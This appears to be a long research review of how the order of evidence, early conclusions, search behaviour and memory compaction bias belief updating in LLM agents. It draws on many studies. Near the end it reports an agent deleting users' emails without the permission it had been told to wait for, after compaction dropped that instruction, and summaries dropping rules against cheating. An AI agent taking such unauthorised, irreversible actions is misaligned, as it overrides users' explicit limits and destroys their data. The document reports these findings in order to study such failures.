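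In the server example, suppose each new clue is favourable with probability 75% if the release is to blame and 25% if it is not, so a favourable clue has a Bayes factor of 3 and an unfavourable one has a Bayes factor of 1/3. After one favourable clue, the agent's belief that the release is to blame is 75%. The probability that the next clue is also favourable is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. That clue would raise the belief to 90%, and an unfavourable one would return it to 50%. The expected belief after the next clue is therefore 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 50% = 75%, the same as the current belief.

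If the agent counts every clue double, one favourable clue takes it to 90%. The next takes it to 98.8% or back to 50%, with an expected value of 80.5%, so its high belief predictably falls on average. An entrenched agent's beliefs instead tend to keep moving in the direction they have already moved. The martingale score is the slope of a regression of belief changes on the beliefs before them, so it is negative for overreaction, positive for entrenchment and zero for a Bayesian.

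Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, applied this score to five frontier models that were planning experiments. In each round, a model proposed a batch of candidates, such as protein variants or reaction conditions, and received their measured results. A second language model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to belong to the best candidate. The team also inferred the first model's beliefs from the batches it proposed. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76, so in this task the models mostly acted on the beliefs they stated.

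The team also corrected a flaw in the usual calculation. If the judging model overestimates an agent's belief in one round, its next estimate will probably be lower, so even a perfectly rational agent appears to overreact. Random variation in stated probabilities would also lower the slope β in EDB-Bio and could account for part of the overreaction there.

After the correction, all the models still overreacted, whether the prompt gave the full names of the chemicals, replaced them with generic labels, or left out the chemistry entirely. This rules out entrenchment as the explanation for their behaviour in these tasks, although their proposals could look entrenched because they stayed close to candidates already in the context.

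The biochemical result does not rule out entrenchment elsewhere. Akke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues, which found that models forecasting real events or reviewing academic papers drifted back towards their initial belief as they went on reasoning. Those models knew a lot about the subject but received no new data. In card-drawing experiments, where prior knowledge was no help, models overreacted to weak signals. In the biochemical tasks, models had both rich prior knowledge and a steady supply of results, and the results outweighed the prior knowledge. An agent may therefore become entrenched if it spends fifty steps thinking about the release, but overreact if it runs fifty new queries.

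These models' beliefs moved most after the first batch of results, and later updates were closer to the right size. If an agent overreacts to its first results and then weighs the rest correctly, the excess stays in its final belief, causing a primacy effect. Akke and colleagues did not reorder the results, so whether this happened in their experiments is unknown.

Models can also overreact so strongly to each new outcome that earlier ones barely affect their choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), Gemini and GPT models chose repeatedly between options and saw the payoffs after each choice. In two of the tasks, the last outcome strongly affected how often they chose the better option, while earlier outcomes had almost no effect. In one task, two trials after the better option had paid more, the models chose it only 50–55% of the time, which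 is close to chance. Human players drew on a longer stretch of experience.

### Whether learning from context is Bayesian

Language models can learn a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Many researchers have proposed that this approximates Bayesian inference. If it were exactly Bayesian, reordering exchangeable evidence could not change a model's final belief.

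Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared several language models with a Gaussian process, which does have this guarantee. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole curves and updates them by Bayes' rule as it receives points on the curve. The researchers gave it and the language models the same points in the same sequences, and the language models had to predict the rest of the curve without writing out any reasoning. The Gaussian process ended in the same state regardless of the order, but the language models could end with different predictions depending on whether they received the most informative points first or last.

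The language models' confidence also fell before it recovered, while the Gaussian process's confidence rose steadily unless a contradictory point disturbed it. The dip came earlier when the most informative points came first, and the models stayed confident in a poorly informed guess for longer when those points came last. Lei and Cooper argue that evidence alone cannot explain the dip, because each new point can only reduce the set of curves that fit. This argument is less convincing than the difference in final states, because if a new point rules out the curve that a reasoner thought most likely, its belief may rightly spread over the remaining ones. The Gaussian process could not lose confidence in this way, because its type of curve was fixed in advance and its uncertainty depended only on where the points were, not on how surprising they were.

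Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the Bayesian hypothesis with a form of the martingale property that doesn't require reordering the evidence. For example, a model that has seen 50 flips of a biased coin can predict the next flip immediately, or it can generate 25 more flips one at a time and then predict. The generated flips add no information about the coin, so the average prediction over many such continuations should equal the immediate prediction. If it doesn't, the model's belief has changed in response to its own guesses, which the researchers call an introspective hallucination.

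Exchangeability requires every position in a sequence to have the same probabilities. If a model assigns heads a 60% probability at flip 51 and a 70% probability at flip 75, it assigns some orders of the same flips a higher probability than others. Violating the martingale property therefore proves that the model's predictions are not exchangeable, and so not Bayesian for this kind of data. The property is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient, so a model that passes the test may still make predictions that are not exchangeable.

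The team tested six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, and compared their continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. Most models passed on coin flips when the continuation was half as long as the observed data, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Models failed more often when the continuation was twice as long as the data. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both models tested on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses also failed.

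The team acknowledges that long continuations are a harsh test. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each invented flip, it has a 22% chance of going wrong somewhere in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. The short continuations therefore provide stronger evidence. But the long ones may be more realistic for an agent, which reads its own earlier output at every step.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact exchangeability fails, but dispute how much this matters. They measure a prediction by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The average excess over the loss of a Bayesian predictor is the price of not being Bayesian. For evidence whose order carries no information, they prove that this price splits into two parts:

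average excess loss of a single order = excess loss of the prediction averaged over orders + cost of using one order

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if order makes no difference. If the Bayesian answer is 50% and a model gives 60% in one order and 40% in the other, the average of its predictions is exactly right, so the first term on the right is zero. Each prediction is still about 0.03 bits worse than the Bayesian answer, entirely because of order.

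The experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 random symbols, the smaller model's excess loss was 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four. The larger model's excess losses were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. On a harder task, continuing a series of paired numbers, the smaller model's excess loss fell from 0.388 bits after 25 pairs to 0.131 bits after 100.

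With hundreds of examples, however, a predictor that only counts how often each symbol has appeared also comes very close to the Bayesian answer. The team therefore compared Qwen2.5 with such a counter. The model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, most clearly when there were few examples. The counter gives zero probability to a symbol that has not yet appeared, whereas the model gave it some.

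The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Falck and colleagues show that the models they tested are not exact Bayesian reasoners, but they do not show how much this failure matters. Chlon and colleagues' equation holds for any predictor, including a very bad one, so it is not evidence that a model is Bayesian, even on average. The evidence for that claim comes from their experiments, in which one family of models came close to being Bayesian on average when the tasks were simple and there was plenty of data.

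Even when the average loss is small, reordering the evidence can also change a decision. If the correct belief were 50% and a model gave 58% in one order and 42% in the other, its excess loss would be only about 0.02 bits. But an engineer who rolls back a release whenever the agent's belief exceeds 55% would do so in one order and not in the other. This example is hypothetical; in the two-symbol task, the smaller Qwen2.5 was off by about four percentage points on average. An agent also sees its evidence in only one order, and usually has a handful of clues rather than 256, so being right on average across orders helps it little.

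### When the question comes

A model's answer can also depend on whether a tester asks for its belief after every item or only at the end. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this choice to matter for people, and it did in a recent experiment. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of evidence for the defence and four for the prosecution in a criminal case. Those who gave a judgement after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. Those who judged each side's evidence as a whole showed no order effect.

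The people who judged piece by piece were also close to Bayesian, given their own estimates of the evidence. At each step they estimated how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant was guilty and if not, and their beliefs mostly changed as those estimates required. But the estimates themselves depended on when they saw the evidence. An agent could go wrong in the same way, in which case checking each update against the agent's own estimate of the evidence's strength would not reveal the order effect.

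The timing of a question also affects language models, but not in the same way as it affects people. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, compared questions asked during the evidence with questions asked after it, and found that many models diverged from the human pattern. The biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. Testers therefore cannot use the human results to predict whether questioning an agent at every step will produce primacy or recency, and they cannot count on the next model to remove the bias.

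That trend may not hold everywhere. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 short criminal cases, varying the order of the evidence and whether the model had to judge guilt halfway through. GPT-4o showed robust order effects, and GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker ones. Asking for the interim judgement also biased the models, though GPT-4o's bias differed in structure from people's.

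An earlier question might matter partly because the model's answer to it becomes part of the context. Lei and Cooper saw this effect when they asked models to predict several points on a curve. Models that gave all the predictions in a single reply, one after another, produced curves that were more internally consistent but less faithful to the data than models that answered each question separately. An engineer who asks an agent for its current best guess every ten steps could influence the final diagnosis in the same way. Asking in a copy of the conversation is safer because the answer never enters the agent's own context.

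### Which doctor spoke first

Most of these experiments use short, controlled items. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to real work, a simulated medical case that passes between language models playing different doctors. The patient is a child who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Medical specialties have long disputed whether infections can cause such symptoms. As expected from this dispute, the simulated neurologist was sceptical, while the simulated rheumatologist found the idea plausible.

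All the doctors wrote in a shared medical record. The researchers kept the 16 appointments but rearranged the neurologists, psychiatrists and rheumatologists into six orders, with three runs of each. Between the groups of specialists and at the end, they measured how strongly a simulated paediatrician believed in the infection, on a scale from 0 to 10. They asked outside the main conversation, so the questions did not affect later appointments.

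The paediatrician's belief depended on the order in which the specialists saw the child. Rheumatologists had the most influence when they came early, and neurologists had the least. The specialists also affected each other. Rheumatologists believed more strongly in the infection after a neurologist had seen the child than after a psychiatrist had. Early notes in the record kept shaping opinions even when later evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes weakened their influence.

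The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 18 runs of one invented case. The evidence also differed between orders. Each specialist could read the earlier notes before writing a new one, so a rheumatologist's note could depend on who had come before. A paediatrician who reads different notes may reasonably reach a different view. The laboratory results varied too, because the simulation produced a result only after a doctor ordered the test. In some runs, a specialist saw a result only because an earlier specialist had asked for it.

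## How early conclusions steer later search and action

When an agent works alone, its early conclusions influence which evidence it collects later, as with the doctors' laboratory tests. Reordering the first few facts can therefore change both what the agent reads and how much weight it gives each fact.

### The feedback loop

In the server example, reading about the release first leads the agent to suspect that it caused the errors and to inspect its code. If the new caching code looks risky, the agent may write that it is probably at fault. That sentence stays in the agent's context and influences its next command, much as a log entry would. An agent that started with the old servers might instead have found a full disk on the database and never looked at the code.

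This loop can produce different conclusions even if the agent makes every update correctly. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% belief that the release is at fault and stops once that belief reaches 90% or 10%. Four independent clues are available, two with a Bayes factor of 3 and two with a Bayes factor of 1/3. If the agent reads the two clues that implicate the release first, its belief rises to 75% and then 90%, and it blames the release. If it reads the other two first, its belief falls to 10%, and it clears the release. Reading all four would have left it at 50% in either order. Both beliefs are correct given the clues read, so the only possible mistake is stopping too soon, and whether the agent did so depends on how much effort more clues would have taken.

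### Changing one early step of a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested the loop by changing how a search began while keeping the question and documents the same. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events so the models could not answer from memory. Ten models could search a collection and open documents.

In one experiment, the first page of search results always listed a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and an irrelevant one. Only the order of the two relevant documents changed. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open both. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models more likely to give that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell. Because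 only the order changed, this is good evidence that it caused the additional errors.

When the models instead received the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt, nine of the ten showed no detectable order effect. Searching therefore seems to make order matter more, but this comparison is less controlled because the second version also removed the cost of opening documents, replaced short previews with full texts, and shuffled the remaining documents.

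Order seems to have affected different models in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 answered incorrectly only in runs where it did not open a document supporting the right answer (43% of 142 such runs, compared with none of the 58 where it did). MiniMax M2.5 opened such a document in 181 runs and still answered incorrectly in 66% of them. These figures show only a correlation, because the models chose which documents to open.

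Another experiment gave agents a record of ten earlier steps that had followed a dead end, and asked them to continue. A control record had the same number of steps and about the same length but covered irrelevant documents, to separate the effect of the earlier work's content from that of the amount of context. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the control, seven of them by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in every run with no earlier record, in 87% of runs after the control, and in 23.5% after the dead end.

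People often persist with a failing plan because they feel responsible for it. Xiao and Yu found no sign of this effect in the models, which switched plans about as often when the prompt described the earlier work as another assistant's. Having the earlier work in the context seems to be enough to make the models persist.

### From a hypothesis to the next query

Xiao and Yu also tested questions with an added sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models with usable data, and did not detectably change in the other three, all Claude models. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool matched keywords, so these queries mostly returned documents about the wrong answer. Luna's searches found at least one document supporting the right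 answer in 20.5% of runs, down from 76%.

However, the models may have been deferring to the user. When they had to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed much less, and the only clear change was an improvement. But these hypotheses were guesses about fictional people, made without any evidence. A hypothesis that an agent forms from its first few search results could have a stronger effect.

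In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how models test their own hypotheses. They adapted a game from a 1960 psychology experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" might test 8, 10, 12. The actual rule is "any rising numbers", so these numbers fit it too, and the person doesn't learn that the guess is wrong. Testing 1, 5, 20 would expose the mistake, because those numbers fit the actual rule but not the guess.

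All eleven models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, contradicted its guess in only about one test in eight. Models that ran more contradicting tests found more of the rules, though this could mean that better models do both. Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, instructions designed to make people consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The instructions also often made the models reason for longer, so better tests may not fully explain the improvement.

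A test that fits the current guess can still be useful if it could prove the guess wrong. If the guess is "any rising numbers" and the real rule is "numbers rising by two", then 1, 5, 20 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it disproves the guess. In the server example, checking the release's code is reasonable as long as some possible result would rule out the release as the cause.

### The agent's own output as evidence

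Once an agent writes down a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the context for every later step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Performance improved significantly when only the most recent turns were kept in the context, but prompting the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. Dropping older turns removes past errors but also shortens the context, so the improvement alone does not show that the errors were hurting performance.

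*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises related experiments in which models looked up words and kept a running sum. Errors in the history caused further errors regardless of model size, but letting the model reason before each answer removed the effect. This result is encouraging, but a running sum is easy to recompute, and an agent that wrote "the release is to blame" forty steps ago may have no quick way to check that claim.

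### Deciding when to stop

An agent also controls what evidence it sees by deciding when to stop. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision with MedEVM, a benchmark built from 1,050 published medical cases. The model sees ten candidate diagnoses, then reads the case's findings one per turn, about 26 on average. After each finding, it either waits for the next one or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case. The model cannot choose which finding comes next, so its conclusions can affect what evidence it sees only by changing when it stops.

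For each case, three other models independently marked the turn at which the findings first rule out every diagnosis except the right one. The team kept only the cases where all three agreed. This deciding turn was around turn 21 on average. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases and judged that 94% were marked accurately.

All nine models often mistimed their diagnoses. Qwen3-8B answered before the deciding turn in 99.1% of cases. Kimi-K2.5 did so in only 15.8%, but gave no diagnosis in about a third. Waiting carried no penalty, so answering early was an avoidable risk. A lack of medical knowledge does not seem to be the main problem, because in runs that reached the deciding turn, the models assigned the right diagnosis an average probability of 70–86%.

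Letting models reason before each decision made them answer early more often. All seven models tested this way answered early in at least 94% of cases, and six became less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and its accuracy on answered cases fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Reasoning may help a model avoid copying an old arithmetic error, as in the running sums, yet still lead it to a diagnosis before it has the evidence it needs, though the MedEVM experiments do not show why.

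### The same findings in a different order

To test the effect of order, Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the deciding turn, in up to four ways per case, and left the rest in place. The shuffling changed the outcome in 29.0–52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. A change could be a different diagnosis or a diagnosis in only one of the two orders.

Early stopping accounts for part of the difference in diagnoses between orders. A model that answers at turn 6 in both orders may have read two different sets of six findings, so it can reasonably reach different diagnoses. When both runs reached the deciding turn, the model had read the same findings in each, and 3.6–20.6% of outcomes still differed. The 3.6% figure comes from only seven cases, because Qwen3-8B almost always stopped earlier; the range for the other eight models was 6.2–20.6%. Cases in which the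 model did not stop early may also be atypical.

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the models' beliefs in these pairs were similar at the deciding turn, and conclude that order affects how models act on what they know. The result is weak evidence that the same belief led to different actions. They measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they have no overlap. The averages ranged from 0.009 to 0.044. If one run gives a diagnosis 80% and the other gives it 90%, with the rest on a single rival, the divergence is 0.010, so even a low value can reflect a noticeable difference in belief. An average can also hide a few pairs with very different beliefs, and those may be the pairs that ended in different diagnoses.

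Random variation is another possible explanation. The team does not report how often a model changes its diagnosis when it reads the same findings in the same order twice. The closest control reassigned the letters A to J among the candidate diagnoses, which alone changed 9.7–28.8% of outcomes. A later experiment with five models allows a closer comparison because it measured the effects of both reordering and inserting irrelevant text, such as a remark about the weather. The last column concerns a system for checking diagnoses, described below.

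| Model | Outcomes changed by reordering | Outcomes changed by irrelevant text | Outcomes changed by reordering, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.4% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.5% | 13.3% | 4.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1% | 18.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.5% | 30.6% | 2.9% |

In every model, reordering changed more outcomes than adding irrelevant text did, so order probably has an effect beyond the models' general instability. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, the difference was only 6 points. The models' ordinary behaviour also varied between experiments, and the team does not explain why. Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 17.0% of cases in the main experiments and in 49.6% in the later one. Without rerunning the cases unchanged, there is no way to tell how much of the headline 29.0–52.9% is due to order.

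### Misleading findings

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues added a finding that pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis to each of 318 cases. They wrote a weak and a strong version of each finding and compared their effects. In one case, a patient with hearing loss has a fungus ball in the middle ear, but the added test result suggests ordinary fluid behind the eardrum. A tissue sample later shows fungal threads, which confirms the correct diagnosis.

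When the finding came early, the strong version immediately raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by 11.1 to 24.6 points more than the weak one did. It also lowered final accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points. Some of this harm comes from models stopping before the correction arrives. But even when the models saw every finding before reporting their beliefs, belief in the wrong diagnosis was 4.4 to 12.5 points higher with the strong version. The complete evidence rules that diagnosis out, so the difference should have been close to zero.

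The models kept responding to new evidence rather than becoming entrenched. A misleading finding immediately shifted belief by a median of 20.2 points when it came early and 26.1 points when it came just after the deciding turn. Because each position follows a different set of findings, this comparison is not a clean test of primacy against recency, but it does show that a model can change its mind too easily even when it has enough evidence to settle a case.

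### Delaying and checking the diagnosis

To test how early stopping affects accuracy, the team reran the cases that each model had answered early and blocked any diagnosis until the deciding turn. After that, the model could answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points, which is strong evidence that stopping early causes models to miss correct diagnoses.

The gate relies on knowing the deciding turn, which a doctor would not in practice. It also deletes each blocked diagnosis from the conversation. The experiment therefore measures the value of the findings the model would have missed, but does not test whether an agent would give up a diagnosis it had already written down.

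Warning signs during a run also predict errors, though this is only a correlation. Feng and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to score how likely each diagnosis was to be wrong. Using the diagnosing model's confidence and the amount of evidence read, it scored a wrong diagnosis above a right one 84.5% of the time. Adding the diagnosing model's tendency to answer and the swings in its confidence raised this to 87.9%.

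For cases where the deciding turn is unknown, the team built a harness, software around the model that controls when it may answer. The harness retrieves notes on how to tell similar diseases apart and asks the model for a diagnosis. A separate call to the same model reviews the evidence. The harness submits the diagnosis only if the review finds no important gap and supports the diagnosis with exact quotations from the findings. With the harness, accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points across the five models, and reordering changed at most 4.5% of outcomes.

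With the harness, the models also answered at the deciding turn much more often, so they were more likely to have read the same findings in both orders. This could explain much of the gain in stability. The accuracy gains had several causes. Removing the notes lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0 points. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most. Even without the notes or the review, a change in response format and bookkeeping raised its accuracy from 46.5% to 75.0%, largely because it left fewer cases unanswered.

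### Signs of commitment inside the model

Premature commitment means settling on a conclusion before the evidence supports it, in a way that makes the conclusion harder to revise later. MedEVM ends each case at the first diagnosis, so it cannot show whether a model would have revised its answer. Some researchers have looked for signs of commitment inside the model while it is still working.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a Llama agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for facts. For each question, they compared the model's internal representations at the fourth step across the ten runs. They call high similarity "representational commitment" because they interpret it as a sign that the runs have settled into the same state. The more similar a question's representations were, the less its runs tended to vary in length (a correlation of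 −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern.

Much of this correlation probably comes from the text the runs retrieved. Runs that had retrieved similar text had similar representations and similar lengths, and the correlation disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for the overlap in the text. It was also absent on hard questions. Similarity didn't distinguish good commitment from bad either, because representations were on average at least as similar for questions the agent consistently got wrong as for those it got right.

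Researchers also tried to cause commitment by telling the agent, after its third step, to commit to a reasoning strategy. With this instruction, run lengths varied 28% less than with an irrelevant instruction of the same length, but not significantly less than with no added instruction. Accuracy did not improve. Both instructions made the agent's representations more similar, but the irrelevant one did not make run lengths more consistent. Similar representations are therefore not enough to show that an agent has committed to anything, let alone that it did so too early.

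*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents commit to early assumptions within a single run. The agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment, in tasks that could take more than 400 tool calls. After reading the runs, the team concluded that agents often got stuck on early assumptions and kept to a narrow set of familiar actions, which they call in-context locking. As supporting evidence, they measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, entropy is 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0.47 bits if one has a 90% probability.

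Luo and colleagues measured entropy only in GLM-4.5, where the median fell over the course of a run and rose again near the end. They take the fall as confirmation of locking, but it could also have harmless causes. A model that has made a hundred similar tool calls can predict the format of the next one, and a model that has correctly worked out a rule should be more certain. Scores improved when the team cleared the history and let the model continue from its notes, but this also shortened the context, so the improvement may not have come from removing old assumptions. To establish locking, researchers would need to change the early assumption and see whether the agent still ignored the same later evidence.

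### What failed runs can show

Studies of failed runs offer many plausible examples of early errors that affect later steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In one database example, an agent builds a table but forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high. The team argues that planning errors are especially damaging because they often come early and affect everything after them.

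A language model assigned the causes of failure, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40 failed runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This means that both recognised the same kinds of error, but it does not show that an early error caused the failure, because agents may make similar errors in successful runs and recover from them. Testing for causation would require correcting the early step, rerunning the task and comparing the outcomes, as Xiao and Yu did with search results.

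The software around an agent can also make it look more committed to a direction than it is. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that kept proposing experiments close to its most recent success, even though its instructions listed other directions. But the workflow was greedy, and the paper notes that any agent following it would have behaved the same way. The agent did suggest returning to an earlier branch if progress stalled, but the workflow had no built-in way to do so.

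## What agent memory does to the order of events

The software around an agent also controls which past observations the model can still read. On a short task, the model can read all of them. On a long one, the software saves records to a store, shortens older text as the context window fills, searches the store for records that look relevant, and adds the results to the context. Each of these steps can preserve the order of events, lose it, or create an order effect that the model alone would not have.

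### Which records survive

A store with limited room has to drop some records, and the order in which they arrive can decide which ones. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated this step by building a memory twice from the same dated records, once in the original order and once in reverse. Their main test used 63 questions about 29 users, each with four to seven records of past conversations. The software grouped records that shared words and kept only the last to arrive in each group. One question was about a user's experience of making a budget with friends. The software kept the record about the budget when the order was reversed, but in the original order it kept a later record about other financial activities.

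The two memories shared almost no records, with an average overlap of 0.057, where 1 means identical. Answers from the two memories disagreed 53 percentage points more often than repeated answers from the same memory, so random variation cannot explain the difference. When one order had displaced the record that supported the right answer, accuracy was 21%. Restoring that record raised accuracy to 88%, while adding an unhelpful record instead gave 28%.

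Reversing the order raised accuracy by 44 points, but only because the useful records tended to come early in this dataset and the software threw early records away. Xu and colleagues designed this memory to expose the problem, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial products. A different design, which kept every record and searched by keyword, gave the model identical text in both orders for all 589 questions. MemoChat, which summarises conversations by topic, used the same records for both orders in 62 of 63 cases but produced different text in all 63. The different text had a much smaller effect on the answers, about 6 points beyond random variation.

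### Three observations become one sentence

In compaction, the model usually writes the summary that replaces earlier text. This summary typically has 90–99% fewer tokens than the original, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and what it keeps can vary from run to run. The agent cannot recover whatever the summary omits unless the software saves a copy elsewhere.

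Suppose the agent investigating the server errors reads three things before its context fills up:

1. The release went live two minutes before the alert (Bayes factor 3).
2. The error messages mention the cache, which the release changed (Bayes factor 3).
3. The database was already slowing down before the release (Bayes factor 1/3).

If the agent starts at 50% and the clues are independent, it should now be 75% confident that the release is to blame. But the summary records this as "The release caused the errors." The agent then learns that two servers still running the old release return the same errors, evidence with a Bayes factor of 1/3. With the full history, its confidence would fall to 50%. If it has only the summary and treats that sentence as 95% certain, its confidence falls to 86%.

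If the agent instead learns about the old servers before the compaction and about the cache after it, the first three clues leave its belief that the release is to blame at 25%, and the summary reads "The release did not cause the errors." If the agent takes this to mean a 5% chance, the cache clue raises its belief only to 14%. The same four observations therefore lead to 86% in one order and 14% in the other, even though the agent updates correctly on the last clue both times.

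The mistake is turning 75% or 25% into near certainty. If the summary had given the probability, the agent would have ended at 50% in both orders, even without the earlier evidence. But a probability is not enough if a later message corrects an earlier observation. If the deployment clock turns out to have been wrong, for example, the agent can correct its estimate only if the summary mentions that the estimate relied on the timing.

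*KVMem* (2026) describes how two different histories can produce the same summary, so a model that reads only the summary cannot tell which history it came from. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the right belief is an average over all the histories that could have produced the summary. For example, if the summary "The release caused the errors" is equally likely to come from a history that supports 75% confidence in that claim and one that supports 95%, the agent should be 85% confident.

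The next compaction starts from the previous summary, so an early conclusion can be copied forward after the evidence for it is gone. The model writing the new summary then has nothing to check that conclusion against.

### What summarisers add

Early conclusions do not always persist word for word. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) analysed 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working on tasks in simulated apps. An automated judge searched the tool results and the previous summary for a source for each entry. It found none for 17.9% of entries overall, 3.4% of exact identifiers and 67.7% of to-do items. These figures are upper bounds, because the judge tended to miss real sources.

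Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Each summary still contained about four such items because the model kept writing new ones. The model therefore seems to preserve an early interpretation less often than it invents a new one at each compaction. An interpretation can still last if the agent acts on it before the next summary drops it.

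In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry, and 22 of those entries had no support in the tool results. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found. When Min and Chen deleted unsupported entries automatically, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 2.1–8.9% across four combinations of model and benchmark. This is better evidence of harm than the failed runs alone, because the agent and the summariser stayed the same. However, the judge accepts the previous summary as a source, so if it misses a guess once, that guess will look supported in later checks.

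### What summaries lose

Losses also build up when an agent compacts its context repeatedly. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 unusual project rules, such as a retry limit of seven instead of the usual three, into an 88-turn conversation. After one round of compaction 91% of the rules remained, after two 62%, and after three 46%. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), agents that kept overwriting their summary recalled 33–56% of twelve facts, while agents that could search an archive of the original text recalled about 95%.

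*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that 62.0% of general knowledge but only 31.5% of specific facts and events remained after three compactions. Evidence in an investigation consists mostly of specific facts and events. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists rejected options, negations, exact values and timestamps among the details that compression tends to remove. Without timestamps, an agent left with "the disk was 97% full" and "the disk was 40% full" cannot tell which reading is more recent.

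A summariser can also introduce its own order effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, added a user instruction to conversations of about 100,000 tokens and checked whether it survived compaction. In one set of conversations, gpt-oss-120b kept the instruction 36% of the time when it came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. With half as much text, the figures were 59%, 70% and 81%, so longer context mainly reduced the survival of early instructions. If the same holds for evidence, a fact from step 3 is less likely to reach the summary than one from step 60, and compaction could favour late facts while still preserving early conclusions.

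The losses can change what an agent does. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for permission before deleting any. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

Benchmark scores may not reflect such losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long research and programming tasks. Compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to the scores of two models with context windows of about a million tokens, probably because the agents could reread their own files. Yet in the programming tasks, the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of three rules against cheating. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and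 2.65 by the thirtieth. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, because the later averages include only runs that compacted many times, and models differed greatly in how many rules they dropped.

### Retrieval with time decay

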